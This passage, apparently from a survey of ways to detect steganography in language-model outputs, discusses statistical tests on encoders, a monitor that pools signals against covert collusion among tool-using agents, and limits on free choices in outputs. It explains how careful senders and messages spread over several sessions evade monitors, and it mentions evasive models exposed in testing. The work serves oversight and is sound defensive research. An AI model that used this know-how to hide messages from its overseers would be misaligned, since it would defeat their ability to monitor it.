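Comparing readers has the same weakness. If a reviewer identified the flawed file in one review out of 35, the receiver would name it correctly 15% of the time instead of 12.5%. The auditor would need each reader to judge about 1,500 reviews before this difference reached twice its standard error.

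Pooling outputs can expose small faults in an encoder if the monitor knows the model's probabilities. According to *STEALTH*, arithmetic coding with 32-bit numbers can never produce some very unlikely tokens, which on Qwen2.5 have a combined probability of 1.7 in a million at each position. Ordinary text would contain one of them about every 590,000 tokens. If a monitor found none in 1.8 million tokens, that would suggest an encoder, because ordinary text of that length has only about a 5% chance of containing none. The tokens that the encoder in *STEALTH* can't produce have a combined probability of about 1 in 70 quadrillion, so no realistic amount of text would reveal their absence.

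Monitors that cannot see inside a model can pool other signals. In *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, Ghanem (2026) proposes combining word frequencies, message timing, patterns of tool use, and links between what agents write and who later benefits. Ghanem would set the alarm threshold using runs known to be innocent. The paper's results are placeholders, so nobody yet knows how well the combination works. The monitor must also recognize which outputs belong together, and Ghanem warns that current methods largely miss hidden messages spread over several sessions.

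### Where to look, and what to standardize

The best positions to examine depend on how careful the sender is. A careless sender puts rare tokens at nearly forced positions, and each adds so much surprise that a monitor can detect the sender quickly. A careful sender uses only open choices, picking each option at its usual rate, so the monitor can only pool frequencies, compare readers or remove the choices. Averaging over a whole text weakens both kinds of evidence because it includes positions that carry none.

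Some texts can't carry information in a particular code. Dimgba and Williams found no usable synonym in 52 of their 160 responses, so a monitor looking for their code could skip nearly a third of the responses. But their code used a fixed list of words, and a different code might have worked in those 52.

Removing free choices during testing has little downside. The fixed template that exposed the evasive models applied only to the auditor's prompts, so customers could still write whatever they liked. A company can run such tests before releasing a model without restricting its ordinary outputs.

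Restricting the outputs themselves has a bigger drawback. If a patch review could contain only "approve" or "reject", it could carry at most 0.47 bits at the usual rejection rate, instead of 3.52, but the programmer would no longer learn why a patch had failed. A comment box would restore both the explanation and the free choices. None of these detection studies measured how much less useful an explanation or a design document would be under such restrictions.
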